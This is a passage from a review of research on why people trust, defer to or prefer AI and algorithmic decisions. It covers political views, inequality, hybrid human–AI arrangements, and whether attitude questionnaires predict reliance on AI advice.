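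These relationships are about as weak as those between trust and choices in the survey of 610 people in Italy. Conservatism alone explained 1 to 4 per cent of the variance in comfort. Women were about 10 points less comfortable than men on a 100-point scale.

Castelo and Ward think conservatives are more sensitive to threats and therefore see AI as riskier. Their data fit this explanation. More conservative participants rated AI as riskier for diagnosis and driving, and after adjustment for perceived risk, conservatism no longer significantly predicted comfort with either. In another experiment, 502 people considered an AI that either drove a car or recommended music. More conservative people rated the driving AI as riskier (0.27) but not the music AI (0.04).

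A similar comparison across 27 tasks found a much weaker relationship. The coefficient between conservatism and trust in AI was −0.04 for tasks with serious consequences and −0.01 for the others. Castelo and Ward report the first figure as highly significant, but they seem to have treated each person's 27 answers as nearly independent, which makes a tiny relationship look more certain than it is.

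Since Castelo and Ward measured conservatism, perceived risk and comfort at the same time, they also can't show which caused which. People who dislike AI for some other reason may call it risky when asked. For example, Castelo and Ward mention that conservatives may distrust AI companies because they often see them as liberal.

If conservatives objected to AI on moral grounds, an argument based on their own moral values might persuade them. To test this, researchers had 188 self-described conservatives read a case for AI in healthcare that appealed either to purity, tradition and loyalty or to fairness and care. Average support was 6.23 in the first group and 6.26 in the second. A 150-word text may be too weak to change anyone's mind, but the result gives no reason to think that moral values explain the political difference. Perceived risk is a belief about what AI might do, and people can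 hold it without having a view on who has the right to decide. The Italian survey gives little more support to a moral explanation, since attitude to authority predicted only one of its nine answers, and the link was weak.

### Expecting unfair treatment from people

The second prisoner prefers the AI because he distrusts the board. *Threat of racial and economic inequality increases preference for algorithm decision-making* (Bigman, Yam and colleagues, 2021) tested whether such distrust leads people to choose algorithms, using four experiments with 2,819 people during the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants imagined that they were severely short of breath and had to choose between two hospitals that were running out of supplies. A doctor decided which patients had priority at one hospital, and an algorithm decided at the other.

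Before choosing, some participants read about inequality in who caught or died from COVID-19. In the first experiment, for example, they learned that African Americans were 33 per cent of Chicago's population but 72 per cent of its COVID-19 deaths, and that white doctors may tend to under-diagnose Black patients. The researchers decided at random who read this. In the first experiment, participants stated their preference on a scale from 1 (definitely the doctor) to 5 (definitely the algorithm), and in the fourth they picked one hospital:

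| Participants | Not told about inequality | Told about inequality |
|---|---|---|
| Black, average preference | 2.02 | 3.09 |
| White, average preference | 2.06 | 2.40 |
| Black, Latino and Indigenous, chose the algorithm | 21% | 33% |
| White, chose the algorithm | 17% | 20% |

Reading about inequality made people more willing to choose the algorithm. The effect was larger for the groups that the inequality harmed, though this difference was statistically significant only in the first two experiments. In the second, Singaporean students who placed themselves lower on the social ladder reacted more strongly. Two-thirds of the Black, Latino and Indigenous participants who had read about inequality still chose the doctor.

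Black and White participants in the first experiment who had not read about inequality had almost the same preference, so belonging to a group that suffers discrimination did not by itself predict who wanted the algorithm. Reading about inequality changed preferences, and the change was larger among people who faced that inequality. Bigman and colleagues recorded race and social status, but their main analyses did not use participants' own experience of discrimination, which might predict preferences better.

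Some participants may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find, since the first text strongly implied that doctors were biased. But the second and fourth texts had a similar effect without mentioning bias by doctors. A more serious problem is that the researchers excluded people who failed checks on their attention or on what they had read. With everyone included, the overall effect was no longer significant in the third experiment (p = 0.086) or the fourth (p = 0.073), although the results of the first two did not change.

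The third experiment also tested possible reasons for the shift towards the algorithm. Among Black participants, reading about inequality lowered respect for doctors' authority, measured by agreement with statements such as "I am completely comfortable submitting to the authority of doctors." But this accounted for only about a tenth of the shift, and a separate measure of trust in physicians explained none of it. So the experiments show that evidence of unfair outcomes can push people towards an algorithm, but not that it does so mainly by making them distrust doctors.

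The texts also did not mention that algorithms can be unfair. Bigman and colleagues note that hospitals have used an algorithm that identified too few of the Black patients who needed special care. People who had also just read about that might have stayed with the doctor.

How people explain inequality may also affect whether they prefer algorithmic decisions. In *External attribution to economic inequality increases algorithm preference*, Wu (2025) reports seven experiments with 961 people in which blaming inequality on external causes increased this preference, including in healthcare and recruitment.

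### Do people who distrust others trust AI more?

The hospital experiments changed what people knew about one kind of human decision. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025) make a bolder claim in *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans*, that people who generally distrust others transfer their trust to AI. They call this "deferred trust". They gave 55 psychology and nursing students at a Colombian university 30 situations, such as wanting to know when the light bulb was invented or wanting revenge on someone. For each, the students chose whom to ask: an AI chatbot, a voice assistant, a friend of their own age, an adult or a priest. They chose adults 35 per cent of the time and the chatbot 28 per cent.

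The researchers then trained machine-learning models to predict who would choose the chatbot in three situations where it was the most popular choice. In all three models, students who trusted priests, peers and adults less were more likely to choose the chatbot.

However, the models predicted students' choices little better than guessing, so how they used trust in priests is not very informative. Given one student who chose the chatbot and one who didn't, the three models gave the higher score to the one who chose it 61, 54 and 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The paper emphasises average precision, on which the models scored between 0.86 and 0.88. But the reported results imply that about 80 per cent of students chose the chatbot in each situation, so random guessing would have scored about 0.8. Always predicting "chatbot" would have been right about 80 per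 cent of the time, while the models were right 61 to 71 per cent of the time.

A fourth model did somewhat better at identifying the students in the group that chose the chatbot most often overall (74 per cent on the first measure). But the students had only five options, three of them human. A student who distrusts priests, peers and adults has to pick either a machine or a person they distrust, so distrust and choosing AI are almost bound to be related.

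A larger survey suggests the opposite. Zhang, Jing and Gu (2026), in *Who Gets More Trust—AI or Humans, and Why?*, asked 289 people in China and 288 in the United States how much they trusted AI, family and close friends, more distant acquaintances, and strangers. In both countries, people who trusted any of these groups of people more also tended to trust AI more. Chinese participants who had suffered more from deception trusted AI software such as chatbots slightly less, whereas deferred trust would lead us to expect them to trust it more. American participants showed no such relationship.

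Some of this may reflect how people use rating scales, because someone who rates everything highly will seem to trust both humans and machines. Zhang and colleagues also cite earlier research that found more trust in AI among people with little trust in others, and a stronger preference for algorithms in more corrupt countries. Their own results are consistent with a weaker version of this idea. Participants in both countries trusted AI less than their family and close friends but more than strangers. A person with ordinary trust in others might therefore ask a friend before an AI, but still prefer the AI to an unknown official.

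The best test would measure attitudes to humans and to algorithms separately and then make people choose between them. *When algorithms and human experts contradict, whom do users follow?* (Pal, Chua and Banerjee, 2025) came close to this with 804 people interested in investing. Participants saw an algorithm recommend buying a share and human analysts recommend selling it, or the reverse. They then rated from 1 to 7 how much they intended to follow each recommendation.

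People who liked both algorithms and human experts had the strongest intention to follow an algorithm that contradicted the experts (an average of 4.80). People who disliked algorithms and liked experts had the weakest (2.88). These results don't support the idea that distrust of humans drives people to algorithms, which predicts the strongest intention among people who like algorithms and dislike experts. Across all participants, those with a better attitude to human experts were slightly more willing to follow the algorithm (a correlation of 0.14).

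Attitude to algorithms correlated much more strongly with the intention to follow the algorithm (0.69), but the two questionnaires measured almost the same thing. One included the statement that using algorithmic recommendations for investment decisions "is a good idea", and the other included a question about whether participants would like to follow such a recommendation. Participants also answered the attitude questions after the intention questions.

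In the investment study, people who intended to follow the algorithm more also tended to intend to follow the analysts more (0.37), although nobody can sensibly follow advice to buy and advice to sell at the same time. Some participants may simply have been keen on investing or on taking advice. Those more willing to take risks rated both recommendations higher. A forced choice or a bet with real money would have made it harder to favour both.

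Distrust of people looks more like a reaction to a particular decision than a general trait that makes someone defer to AI. A patient who has just learned that doctors treat people like her worse has a specific reason to avoid one doctor's judgement, but someone who thinks badly of everyone may also think badly of machines and the people who built them.

### Dislike of machines or liking for humans

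Participants who prefer a doctor to an algorithm may have nothing against the algorithm and simply value the doctor more, though researchers often describe them as averse to the algorithm. Morewedge, one of the researchers behind the idea of uniqueness neglect, argued in 2022 that people prefer humans mainly when it is unclear what counts as a good decision, or when the decision involves their identity.

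The experiments on control partly support this argument. Participants had no significant overall preference between a human expert and an algorithm for investing, where success is easy to define. They slightly preferred the human for dating (an average of 3.5, where 4 is neutral). Schaap and colleagues conclude that there is little evidence for a general aversion to algorithms once people receive equal information about both options.

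The hospital experiments can also help to separate the two explanations. The added texts described inequality among people and gave no new information about the algorithm, yet more participants chose the algorithm after reading them. A good opinion of the human alternative must therefore have been part of the reason participants avoided the algorithm. In the third experiment, people with more respect for doctors' authority also tended to prefer the algorithm less (r = −0.16).

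However, liking for humans can't explain everything. Each participant in the missile experiment rated only one decider, and those who rated the machine gave it 1.69 out of 5, close to the lowest possible score. They would probably have objected to it even without a human to compare it with. The driving experiment is less clear, because the computer scored 2.80, near the middle of the scale, and the gap came largely from the human driver's 4.33.

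Most of these answers also concern imagined situations, in which people lose nothing by standing by a moral principle. But a survey may be a fair way to measure what people think ought to happen, because someone can object to computers deciding parole without ever facing a parole hearing.

### Politics and the purpose of the algorithm

Castelo and Ward published the political results in December 2021, a year before ChatGPT, when many people associated AI more with driverless cars than with a chatbot they used at work. Views of AI and the companies behind it may have changed enough since then to weaken or reverse the difference between liberals and conservatives.

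More recent evidence suggests that the link between political views and attitudes towards an algorithm depends heavily on what the algorithm is for. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) compares reactions to algorithms that treat groups fairly, favour historically disadvantaged groups ("affirmative" algorithms) or favour historically privileged ones. Participants of every political leaning, race and gender approved of the fair algorithms and condemned those that favoured privileged groups.

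Participants disagreed about the affirmative algorithms. For hiring, liberals rated these as highly as the fair algorithms, while conservatives considered them as unfair as the discriminatory ones. For bail decisions, racial minorities favoured affirmative algorithms as much as fair ones. A single question about comfort with AI would miss these differences, because a conservative who rejects an affirmative hiring algorithm may be willing to let a different algorithm make the choice.

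## What a preference for hybrid human–AI decisions shows

When people can choose a human, an AI or a combination of the two, many choose the combination. They can have quite different arrangements in mind, and they can want the same arrangement for different reasons. Their choice therefore doesn't necessarily show a level of trust in AI halfway between deference and resistance.

### Ways to combine a human and an AI

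Suppose a bank has a loan officer and an AI that predicts who will repay. The AI could make a recommendation and the officer could decide. Or the AI could decide and the officer could review all of its decisions, only those where its prediction is uncertain, or only those that rejected applicants appeal. Or the officer and the AI could score each application separately and the bank could average the scores, so that neither can overrule the other.

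An applicant who wants a person to answer for the decision would probably accept an officer who takes advice from an AI, but might reject an average of the officer's and the AI's judgments because no particular person has made the decision. An applicant who cares only about accuracy might prefer the average, since an officer can ignore the AI's advice when it is right.

*Beyond AI advice* describes another arrangement, the hybrid confirmation tree, in which a human and an AI judge the same case independently. If they agree, their answer is final, and if they disagree, a second human decides. In every dataset the researchers tested, the tree was more accurate than a human who received the AI's advice. But a hybrid is not always more accurate than its best member. If each human is right 70 per cent of the time, the AI is right 75 per cent of the time and all three make mistakes independently,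 the tree is right 80.5 per cent of the time. If each human is right only 60 per cent of the time, the tree's accuracy falls to 72 per cent, below the AI's 75 per cent, and the bank would do better to use the AI alone.

When people choose "both" in a survey, we can rarely tell which arrangement they have in mind. In the Italian survey, for example, the AI only supported the human interviewers, but it seemed to have a vote on the mortgage committee. For the criminal trial, a single option covered both roles.

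Some arrangements are hybrid in name only. In KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), a survey in 47 countries, about two-thirds of employees said they had relied on AI output without evaluating it. A loan officer who does this with every application is in effect letting the AI decide.

### Why people might choose "both"

People may prefer hybrid decisions because they have thought it through and believe that humans and AI correct each other's errors. If a person's estimate is 14 pounds too low and an algorithm's is 14 pounds too high, their average is right, but if both are 14 pounds too low, averaging doesn't help. The benefit therefore depends on whether the two make different mistakes. Choudhary and colleagues (2023) argue in *Human-AI ensembles* that a combination can help even when neither is clearly more accurate.

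People who choose "both" for this reason should think well of human experts and of AI, and expect the two to fail on different cases. They should give hybrid advice more weight than advice from either source alone. They should also abandon the hybrid if they learn the AI does better without the human.

Other people may want a human to have the final say, or to be accountable if something goes wrong. This preference should go with a strong wish for control and the belief that machines lack the kind of mind a moral decision requires. These people should accept an AI that advises but reject an average of human and AI judgments that no human can overrule. Evidence that human involvement makes decisions less accurate should not change their minds much, particularly for moral decisions.

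People may also choose "both" because they are unsure. Someone who has never thought about whether an AI should judge mortgage applications may pick it because it seems safe. Consumer researchers have found a similar pattern, called the compromise effect, in which products tend to become more popular when they sit between two extremes. People who choose "both" for this reason will probably know little about AI, feel little confidence in their choice and give middling answers to other questions. Their choice will probably also change easily with the question's wording or the other options.

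### Choosing a hybrid adviser and using its advice

If people believe that hybrid advice is more accurate, they should use it more. *The impact of hybrid human–algorithm advice and cost on advice solicitation* (*Decision*, 2025) reports two experiments that tested whether people use hybrid advice more. Participants forecast geopolitical events, chose an adviser, saw its advice and then decided whether to revise their forecasts. When a hybrid adviser was available, they usually chose it over a human or an algorithm alone. But they revised their forecasts no differently after hybrid advice than after other advice, and having a hybrid adviser available did not make their forecasts more accurate.

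Participants had the final say whichever adviser they chose, so a demand for human control cannot easily explain the hybrid adviser's popularity. They might still have wanted a human to vouch for the advice. Otherwise, they may have believed the hybrid was accurate, which should have made them use its advice more, or mildly preferred the option that looked safest, which need not have had that effect.

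The lack of improvement in accuracy was unexpected. In *Effects of Hybridization on Trust in Forecasting Advice*, Himmelstein (2022) preregistered the prediction that people in a later study would revise their forecasts more often when hybrid advice was available and become more accurate as a result. In three earlier studies, people had revised their forecasts only about half the time, although the advice would have improved them on average. All of that advice combined many people's judgements, however it was labelled. If the advice in the *Decision* experiments was also about equally good from every source, hybrid advice could have improved accuracy only by persuading more people to use it.

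In the *Decision* experiments, participants who had to pay for advice asked for it more selectively, and their accuracy improved more when they did ask. Himmelstein's third study had already found that people chose hybrid advice most often even when they had to give up part of their possible bonus to see advice. This shows that people were willing to pay for advice, but to learn how much they value hybrid advice in particular, researchers would have to charge more for it than for advice from the other sources.

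Cillo, Sessa and colleagues (2026), in *The role of expectations and explicit accuracy information*, asked people how accurate they expected advice to be from an algorithm, from human experts and from a "human-in-the-loop" system, in which a human contributes judgement to an algorithm's output. Participants expected the human-in-the-loop system to be the most accurate, but they did not use its advice more. Telling participants how accurate the sources were increased their use of advice from every source, and they used the more accurate sources most, whatever their type.

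These expectations are evidence that at least some people really think the combination is better. It is harder to explain why they did not act on this belief, because within each source, people who expected more accuracy used the advice more. Perhaps the difference in expectations was too small to have a detectable effect. Suppose that people move 5 per cent further towards advice for each 10 points of accuracy they expect, and that the hybrid label raises their expectations by 4 points. They would then move only 2 per cent further towards hybrid advice, which few experiments could detect.

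Other studies have also found that people can prefer a hybrid approach without following its advice more. In *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice*, Budescu and Himmelstein found that people said they preferred hybrid advice but were no more persuaded by it. Kornowicz and Thommes found that having experts and an algorithm select a model's features together was popular but did not detectably change how often people followed the model.

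### The option to adjust an algorithm

Control has a larger effect when people must decide whether to use an algorithm at all. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to predict how real high school students had ranked on a maths test, using nine facts about each student. Participants earned more for more accurate predictions. They could rely on their own forecasts or on those of a statistical model, which they knew was wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average. The researchers decided at random how far participants could change the model's forecasts if they chose it:

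| Changes allowed | Chose the model, first experiment | Chose the model, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 47% |
| Any change to 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73% | not tested |
| Up to 10 percentiles on each forecast | 76% | 71% |
| Up to 5 percentiles on each forecast | not tested | 71% |
| Up to 2 percentiles on each forecast | not tested | 68% |

Participants found a limit of 2 percentiles on changes to the model's forecasts almost as appealing as a limit of 10, which suggests that they didn't mainly want to correct the model's mistakes. If they had, the lower limit should have been much less popular, because even perfect adjustments within it could have reduced the model's average error only from 17.5 to 15.5 percentiles. Under the rules of the second experiment, both errors earned the same 20-cent bonus. Participants also changed each forecast by less than they were allowed,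 by an average of 5 percentiles when the limit was 10 and 1.33 when it was 2.

This is the best evidence that people want some control for its own sake, although participants may not have realized how little a 2-percentile change could achieve. This control also made their forecasts more accurate, because more of them used the model, which forecast better than most people did on their own.

In a further experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people also preferred to use another participant's forecasts when they could modify them, so the wish to adjust a forecast is not limited to those made by machines. These participants wanted control over their own earnings. Someone may want that without believing that a human should have the final say over other people's parole or mortgages.

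Letting people adjust a model's forecasts can also change their attitudes. In a third experiment, with 818 people, the researchers decided who could adjust the forecasts in the first ten rounds. Participants who could adjust them were more satisfied with the process and more likely to believe that the model was better than they were. High trust after the task may therefore result from the hybrid arrangement rather than explain why people wanted it.

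Managers also seem to want more than a token share of control. In *Human-machine collaboration in managerial decision making*, Haesevoets, De Cremer and colleagues (2021) asked managers how acceptable decisions would be if humans and machines had different amounts of say. Acceptance rose with the human share until it reached about 70 per cent, then levelled off.

These managers did not simply choose the midpoint, an equal split. But acceptance levelled off instead of falling, so they also seem to have been about as comfortable with little or no machine involvement. Their answers look more like tolerating AI in a minor role than wanting a partnership.

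The 70 per cent figure would be hard to justify by accuracy alone. If a manager and an AI make independent errors and neither tends to guess too high or too low, giving the manager 70 per cent of the weight is most accurate only when the AI's typical error is about one and a half times the manager's. Managers who want that split even when the AI is as accurate as they are must either overrate themselves or care about something besides accuracy.

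### Decisions about other people

People affected by a decision have no control over it whether an official or an AI makes it, but they may still want an official to be responsible. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, studied this in the context of a city's search for illegal holiday rentals. They interviewed 21 people who rented out holiday properties, then showed 223 people a scenario in which either an AI worked alone or a human and an AI worked together.

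Participants thought the hybrid was more capable and more concerned for the people affected. Further analysis suggested that they also thought it had more integrity, meaning it would stick to acceptable principles. Those who rated ability and integrity higher also tended to consider the process fairer. These ratings are consistent with a belief that humans and AI correct each other's mistakes (ability) and a demand for accountable decisions (integrity). Both seem to have contributed to the hybrid's appeal in this case.

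The human's role may also matter. Yurrita and colleagues describe two earlier studies in which people did not consider decisions fairer when a human supervised the AI than when the AI decided alone. The human checked every decision in one study and only those where the AI was unsure in the other. In a third study, by Nagtegaal, the human decided after seeing the AI's advice, and people did consider this fairer for simple tasks. Perhaps people doubt that a supervisor will intervene. The three studies differed in other ways, though, so they are weak evidence about which role people prefer.

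Nagtegaal also found that, for complex tasks, people favoured a hybrid over a human deciding alone only when they judged the two side by side. When different people judged each arrangement separately, they showed no such preference. Some of the preference for "both" may therefore come from seeing the options together, although a direct comparison may also help people notice real advantages.

*How do citizens perceive the use of Artificial Intelligence* (Haesevoets, Verschuere and Van Severen, 2024) reports three studies of people in the UK. Respondents generally wanted AI to have considerably less weight in government decisions than politicians, citizens or human experts. They wanted it to advise these groups rather than decide by itself, and thought it more suitable for decisions with little ideological content.

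The same respondents thought AI contributed to the legitimacy of government decisions mainly by improving their results, and less by representing citizens or following a proper procedure. This suggests that many people see AI's role as improving the answer and humans' role as making it acceptable. One person can therefore have both of the considered reasons for wanting a hybrid.

In *Exploring citizens' stances on AI in public services*, 20 people who saw a prototype of an AI-based welfare service were generally positive about it. Keeping humans in the loop reassured them, as did openness about the data and the model's logic. Their high trust in government also contributed. Someone who distrusts the welfare office may find a human caseworker much less reassuring.

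A larger survey had no hybrid option, but its results suggest that many people's preferences are weak. Bambauer and Risch's *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers?*, from Brookings, describes a survey in which about 4,000 people each chose a human or an algorithm to make one decision, such as whether to approve a bank loan or impose a traffic fine. Overall, 52.2 per cent chose the algorithm. When people knew nothing about either's accuracy, 65 per cent chose the human. When one made far fewer errors than the other, 74 per cent chose the more accurate one.

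The survey randomly assigned each person to a human or an algorithm and then asked whether they wanted to switch. Of those who started with the algorithm, 62 per cent kept it, while 42 per cent of those who started with the human switched to the algorithm. The starting assignment therefore changed the share choosing the algorithm by 20 percentage points. People whose preferences shift this easily might well pick "both" if a survey offered it, even without a firm view about how humans and AI should work together.

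### Who chooses "both"?

Very little direct evidence shows which attitudes distinguish people who choose a hybrid. In the Italian survey's trial question, trust in automation distinguished people who wanted a hybrid from those who wanted humans alone, but not from those who wanted only the AI. Most other research on hybrids reports average preferences, not how the people who choose each option differ.

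To single out people who choose "both", an attitude must be stronger or weaker among them than among both other groups. Trust in AI probably isn't such an attitude, because it should be lowest among people who choose a human alone and highest among people who choose an AI alone. The three possible reasons for choosing "both" predict different patterns:

| Attitude | Choose human alone | Choose both | Choose AI alone |
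|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that humans and AI make different mistakes | Weaker | Stronger | Weaker |
| Demand that a human have the final say | Stronger | Stronger | Weaker |
| Uncertainty about the choice | Weaker | Stronger | Weaker |

An ordinary correlation between an attitude and the amount of AI a person wants could easily miss the first and last patterns, because in both, the attitude rises from one group to the next and then falls. The Italian result for trust fits all three reasons. For example, people who insist on a human judge may want the judge to use AI if they trust it and to work alone if they distrust it.

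A better study would first measure all three attitudes, ideally some weeks before people made any choice. To measure the belief about mistakes, researchers could ask how many of 100 cases the human and the AI would both get right, how many only one would get right, and how many both would get wrong. Two respondents might both expect the human and the AI to get 80 cases right each. The first might expect them to get the same 80 right, so combining them could never help. The second might expect the human and the AI each to get 15 cases right that the other gets wrong, so a perfect combination would get 95 right.

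Participants would then choose a human, an AI or a clearly described hybrid to make a decision with real consequences for them, such as whether an essay they had written won a prize. The researchers would randomly change the terms of the choice and see who changed their minds:

| Change to the choice | People who expect different mistakes | People who demand human control | People who are unsure |
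|---|---|---|---|
| The hybrid averages two scores, and no human can overrule the result | Keep the hybrid | Switch to the human | Mostly keep the hybrid |
| Participants learn that the AI alone is more accurate than the hybrid | Switch to the AI | Keep the hybrid | Often switch to the AI |
| Participants can answer "no preference" | Keep the hybrid | Keep the hybrid | Often choose "no preference" |

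The study would also need many participants. If only 5 per cent of people chose the AI alone, a sample of 610 would include about 30 of them, which is too few to detect anything but large differences between them and the people who chose "both". A sample of 4,000 would include about 200.

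## Do questionnaire answers predict what people do?

People like hybrid advisers but don't use their advice more than other advice. Similar gaps between answers and behaviour may exist for trust, self-confidence, thinking style and moral outlook, which researchers measure mostly with questionnaires. These attitudes can explain deference only if people's answers are related to what they do when they receive advice. Sceptics point to experiments in which people stated a clear preference that made no difference to their behaviour. Others reply that the questions were too general, and that answers match behaviour better when the questions concern the particular advice people received.

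### Preferences and the use of advice

The sceptics' main evidence comes from two studies Budescu and Himmelstein published in 2023. Participants forecast geopolitical events and could revise their forecasts after seeing advice. They said they preferred human advice about politics and algorithmic advice about economics. In the second study, they said they preferred hybrid advice to either. But these preferences did not affect how persuasive they found advice from each source. Whether they revised their forecasts depended mainly on how far the advice was from their own forecast and on the adviser's relative confidence.

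People may follow advice from an adviser they would not have chosen. *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (2025) reports three experiments in which 1,176 people made investments for real money, with recommendations from either ChatGPT or a financial professional. Participants followed ChatGPT's recommendations more often and were more satisfied with them. Yet when participants could choose their adviser, most chose the professional. The paper suggests that people are unsure what AI can do until they see its recommendations, which may explain this choice.

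Some studies may also contradict each other because they used different measures. Earlier research found that people forecasting from several facts about a case preferred algorithms until they received feedback on results, and then preferred human judgement. Research on forecasting from a series of past values, such as monthly sales, found the opposite. Harvey and De Baets, in *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts*, point out that the first group of studies measured preferences and the second measured how much people used advice, which could explain the reversal.

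However, a mismatch between average preference and average use does not show that individual preferences are irrelevant. Suppose 60 of 100 people prefer human advisers and 40 prefer AI:

| | Weight given to human advice | Weight given to AI advice |
|---|---|---|
| 60 people who prefer humans | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 40 people who prefer AI | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Average of all 100 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Everyone gave more weight to the source they preferred. A researcher who compared only averages might miss this and conclude that preferences don't matter, because most people preferred humans but people on average gave both sources the same weight.

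Musso and Kappes (2023), in *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making*, found a weak version of this pattern. They asked 138 people in one study and 578 in another to rate their preference for an AI or human adviser from 0 (strongly AI) to 100 (strongly human). Participants then played an investment game for real money, with advice from either an AI or a human in every round. In the first study, the average preference was 57, slightly in favour of humans. Participants gave the advice an average weight of 0.43, with no difference between human and AI advice. But people with strong preferences gave more weight to the adviser they preferred. The second study replicated these results.

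Musso and Kappes still conclude that preferences "barely matter". People's intention to take advice from a source predicted their behaviour better than their preference between human and AI advisers did. This makes sense because the preference question asks people to compare an AI with a human adviser, whereas someone who has just received AI advice has to compare it with their own first answer. A person might prefer a financial adviser to an AI and still think the AI knows more about shares than they do.

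The same distinction weakens another of the sceptics' examples. Kornowicz and Thommes describe an "attitude-behavior-gap" because people preferred models whose features experts and an algorithm had chosen together, but relied on all the models about equally. However, everyone who stated a preference received the method they chose, so the experiment could not show how much they would have relied on a method they had rejected. People's views on how to build a model are also only loosely related to whether its prediction about a particular patient seems right to them.

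### Matching the question to the decision

Attitudes often predict behaviour poorly. In 1977 Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein proposed that an attitude predicts an act best when the two match in their target, action, context and time. Asking people whether they trust one AI's advice about a headache should therefore be a better predictor of whether they follow it than asking whether they trust technology in general.

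Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2026), in *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*, provide a useful comparison. They gave each of 385 people in the UK one of 27 descriptions of a patient's symptoms. Participants decided whether to seek emergency care, see a doctor in the next few days or let the problem get better on its own. They then saw advice from OpenAI's o3 model, decided again and completed several questionnaires. For 146 of them, the AI disagreed with their first decision, so they could show reliance by switching to its advice:

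| What the trust questionnaire was about | Correlation with switching | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| This piece of health advice | 0.35 | 0.20 to 0.49 |
| The automated system | 0.24 | 0.09 to 0.39 |
| Technology in general | 0.07 | −0.10 to 0.23 |

The correlations rise as the questions become more specific, as Ajzen and Fishbein's proposal predicts. Based on the published figures, the difference between 0.35 and 0.07 is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). There is weaker evidence that the new scale predicts behavior better than the questionnaire about the system does (p is about 0.09).

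The new scale may also do well partly because its questions are about what people have just done. One of its five trust statements is "I feel positive about relying on the AI's advice." Someone who has just decided to go to hospital because the AI recommended it is likely to agree. The more closely a question matches the decision, the harder it is to tell whether the answer predicts the decision or just describes it.

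The comparison also put the questionnaire about technology in general at a disadvantage, because each person made only one decision. By the same logic, a general attitude should predict a general pattern of behaviour. Knowing that someone is religious helps us little in predicting whether they went to church last Sunday, but more in predicting how often they go in a year. A general readiness to trust technology might similarly predict how often someone follows advice from many different systems.

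Observing more decisions per person doesn't always reveal a strong link between attitudes and behavior. The dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' study each judged 24 images, yet their general propensity to trust technology had only a tiny relationship with their reliance on the AI, through their trust in it. But they all used the same system, so the study didn't test whether trusting people rely more on machines across different settings.

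### General attitudes in two experiments from 2026

Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment with real and AI-generated faces in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*. Participants agreed with the guidance on an average of 48.4 of the 80 faces if they thought it came from an AI and 46.9 if they thought it came from humans. Chance could easily explain this difference (p = 0.37).

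Afterwards, participants completed the General Attitudes towards AI scale. Agreement with its positive statements had no detectable relationship with performance. But people who agreed less with its negative statements, such as "I find Artificial Intelligence sinister", were worse at telling the faces apart. In the group with AI guidance, one point less agreement on the five-point scale corresponds to roughly three more mistakes in 80 faces. The relationship was not significant in the group with human guidance, but the researchers analysed the two groups separately, and a significant result in only one does not establish that the groups differ.

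People with favourable attitudes to AI seem to have done worse because they were less selective about when to follow the guidance, rather than because they followed it more overall. Pearson and colleagues calculated a score that they interpret as a tendency to call faces real. The score seems to measure readiness to follow the guidance instead, because its formula uses how often people were right when the guidance was right and how often they were wrong when it was wrong. Both rates would be high for someone who always followed the guidance. The average scores in the paper fit this reading closely. Attitudes to AI had no significant relationship with the score.

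Fabio, Rantuccio and Bruno (2026), in *The ChatGPT source cue shapes answer acceptance in a reasoning task*, found no link between attitudes and the effect of an AI label. They asked 103 people to judge whether the answers to 30 short maths and logic problems were correct. The researchers had written all the answers but labelled half "ChatGPT" and half "Computer". Participants accepted 68.0 per cent of the answers labelled ChatGPT and 63.4 per cent of those labelled Computer.

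The researchers then checked whether this gap was larger for people with particular attitudes. It was almost uncorrelated with trust in AI (0.01), positive attitudes to AI (−0.01) and negative attitudes to AI (0.02). Its correlation with scores on a critical thinking questionnaire was slightly stronger but not significant (−0.13).

The study had little chance of finding a link, so its results support the sceptics less strongly than they appear to. Both labels named a machine, so someone who trusts technology might accept more answers from both, which would not affect the gap between them. The label also seems to have affected people in much the same way, so the task revealed little difference between them for a questionnaire to predict. When the researchers allowed the label's effect to differ from person to person in their statistical model, they estimated that variation as zero.

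### Traits that predict attitudes but not behaviour

A personality trait that predicts favourable attitudes to AI may not predict greater reliance on it. Agreeableness, one of the "Big Five" personality traits, describes how cooperative and considerate a person is. In a survey of 639 people in the UK and Arab countries, more agreeable people had more favourable attitudes to AI. But in the flood-barrier experiment in *Personalized to Persuade*, more agreeable people relied on the AI less.

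Both results could be true. An agreeable person may speak well of AI in a survey but hesitate to side with it against human experts, as the flood experiment required. Differences between the samples or chance could also explain the contrast.

Researchers can't infer that a trait predicts reliance on AI just because the trait predicts an attitude and the attitude predicts reliance. Suppose agreeableness has a correlation of 0.2 with liking AI, and liking AI has a correlation of 0.3 with following its advice. The correlation between agreeableness and following the advice could be anything from −0.87 to 0.99, so researchers have to measure it directly.

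Some traits predict behaviour. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss reasoning questions with a chatbot that tried to persuade them of a right or wrong answer. Those who scored high on need for cognition were the best at resisting persuasion. Shaw and Nave likewise found a lower rate of surrender among such people when they pooled their experiments. But the chatbot was sometimes right, so resisting it did not always show good judgement.

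### What can create or hide a relationship

Many of the positive results are hard to interpret because participants answered questions about trust or attitudes after the task, so their answers may partly reflect what they had just done. This applies to the studies of health advice, faces, skin lesions and fact-checking, and to Shaw and Nave's measure of trust. Asking beforehand avoids this problem, but people who have just said they trust AI may try to act consistently with their answer. Leaving several weeks between the questionnaire and the task would reduce both problems.

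Good experiences with an AI can also make people both trust it and use it. Jones and colleagues gave each participant five conversations with a chatbot and decided at random how often it would argue for the right answer. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they later followed the chatbot 67 per cent of the time if it had always been right and 21 per cent of the time if it had always been wrong. A survey given only at the end might have shown that people who trusted the chatbot relied on it more, even if everyone had started with the same attitude.

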